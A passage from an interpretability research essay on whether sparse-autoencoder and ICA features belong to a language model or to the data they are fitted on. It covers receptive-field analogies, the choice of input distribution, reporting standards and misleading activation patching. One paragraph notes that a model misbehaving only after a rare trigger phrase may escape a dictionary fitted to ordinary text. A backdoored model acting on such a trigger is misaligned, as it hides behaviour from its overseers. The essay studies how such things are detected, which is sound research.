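| 1 | 1 and 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 76° |

The cell follows the same formula in every row, so a change in its linear receptive field does not by itself show that the cell has changed.

Nonlinear cells do not always behave this way. Suppose the response is r = g(⟨k, x⟩), so that the cell applies one filter k and then a nonlinear function g. If the stimuli are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the best linear filter is

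Σ⁻¹E(x r) = E( g′(⟨k, x⟩) ) k.

It points along k for every Σ, unless the average of g′ is zero. Changing Σ changes only its length. As with ICA, the direction stays the same when the data changes if the model's assumptions hold.

*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review of the field, sets the goal of predicting a cell's response to any stimulus. It describes a model of a retinal cell, with one filter and one nonlinear function, that explained 81 percent of the variance in responses to new noise of the same contrast. But the model's predictions would quickly get worse if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed. Higher contrast, for instance, weakens the filter and shortens the period over which the cell adds up light.

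Their remedy is to add the mechanisms that adjust the filter to the model. If this succeeds, a single set of equations describes the cell for all stimuli, and the changes in the filter follow from fixed rules. A defender of fixed features could hope for the same in a language model.

For language models, part of this goal can already be met, because the weights are known and running the network gives its activations for any input. The network doesn't change between inputs, and earlier text affects it only through the prompt, which is part of the input. So when a fitted description fails on new text, the error is in the description. This argument works well for probes and transcoders, which, like receptive-field models, predict a quantity chosen in advance.

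It works less well for the choice of a basis. A neuroscientist starts with a cell and tries to predict its response, whereas ICA and SAEs are used to find which quantities to describe. In the four-point example, both pairs of axes reconstruct every activation from both corpora exactly. Even perfect prediction on arbitrary inputs would give no reason to prefer one pair, so a better model of the activations would not necessarily make the directions independent of the data. Evidence about how later layers use the activations could help, unless those layers use several bases.

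### Which inputs should count

It is hard to choose one distribution as the right one for identifying a network's features. The training data are an obvious candidate, because the weights were trained to reduce the loss on them, but they often come from several different stages. A chat model learns from web text, then from conversations, and often from text that earlier versions of the model wrote during reinforcement learning. These stages have very different sizes, and weighting them by number of tokens would give the conversations almost no influence. Developers also often keep the data secret. And a feature can matter on inputs unlike anything in the training set, which is where researchers may most need to know what the network does.

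Cho and colleagues trained their SAEs on text generated by the model itself, which avoids the need for an outside corpus. This text still depends on the sampling procedure, since more random sampling produces different text from the same weights. It also underrepresents inputs that a model receives but seldom generates, such as misspelled questions or harmful requests. Models also become harder to compare, because if a base model and its chat version each generate their own corpus, f and D change together.

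The safety argument about fruit and skin lesions depends on deployment inputs. These change as new users and applications arrive, so a feature could stop belonging to the network itself even if the weights stay the same. Past inputs may also lack the cases under investigation. If a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase, a dictionary fitted to ordinary conversations may have no latent for that trigger. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that nobody has tried.

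Identifying features over all possible inputs would remove the dependence on any particular use of the network, but there is no natural choice of how often each input should occur. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. Sampling these strings uniformly would be like showing white noise to a biological neuron, and it would rarely produce the combinations of words that activate features for legal arguments or jokes.

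Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem covers every possible input, so it does not depend on how often each one occurs. If its assumptions hold, the features belong to the network in a strong sense, because their definition does not depend on D. But a single strange string can violate the assumptions, and nobody can check every string. When SAEs are tested on samples, the results again depend on how often different inputs occur.

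None of the four candidates suits every purpose. It seems better to choose a class of distributions that fits the question, such as conversations in many languages for a study of refusal, and to state the class.

### What to report about a feature

The different views call for different evidence:

| View of features | Data | Refits | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network has one set | Varied inputs, including artificial ones outside the usual range | Very different corpora should return the same directions | Interventions on inputs outside the fitted data |
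| The data select from a fixed set | The corpus and the feature's frequency in it | Larger dictionaries should recover the missing features wherever they occur | The same effect on every corpus where the feature occurs |
| Features relate a network to its data | The input distribution, as part of the feature's description | Gradual mixtures of two corpora show when a direction turns or disappears | A separate effect for each distribution |
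| Several bases coexist | Text that exercises different tasks | Different directions may be right for different tasks | Separate tests for each part of the network that reads the layer |

On any of these views, the claim "the model has a feature for legal citations" is incomplete. A more useful report would state that a direction recurred in, say, 18 of 20 refits on English legal and news text, compared with 19 of 20 refits on one corpus with new seeds. It would add that removing the direction changed the model's predictions after case names. It would also give the layer, the dictionary size and the rule for choosing tokens, since all of these can affect the result.

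A causal test can mislead even when the data are well chosen. A commenter on Apollo Research's post asked how an intervention could distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to it. Removing a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a feature removes 49 percent of the feature's squared contribution, so the output may well change in the expected way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part of another, can change behaviour as intended and still mislead an analyst about how the network works. Suppose a concept is +1 or −1 along a direction a that has no effect on later layers. Those layers depend only on a perpendicular direction b, and the value along b is always zero on D. An analyst patches along v = (a + b)/√2, where the value does vary with the concept. Replacing a positive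 example's value along v with a negative example's changes the activation from a to −b. The output changes because the patch introduces a nonzero value along b, although the network never uses b for this concept on D. Patching a and b separately would reveal the mistake, since neither patch would change the output. Later layers don't depend on a, and the value along b is the same in both examples.
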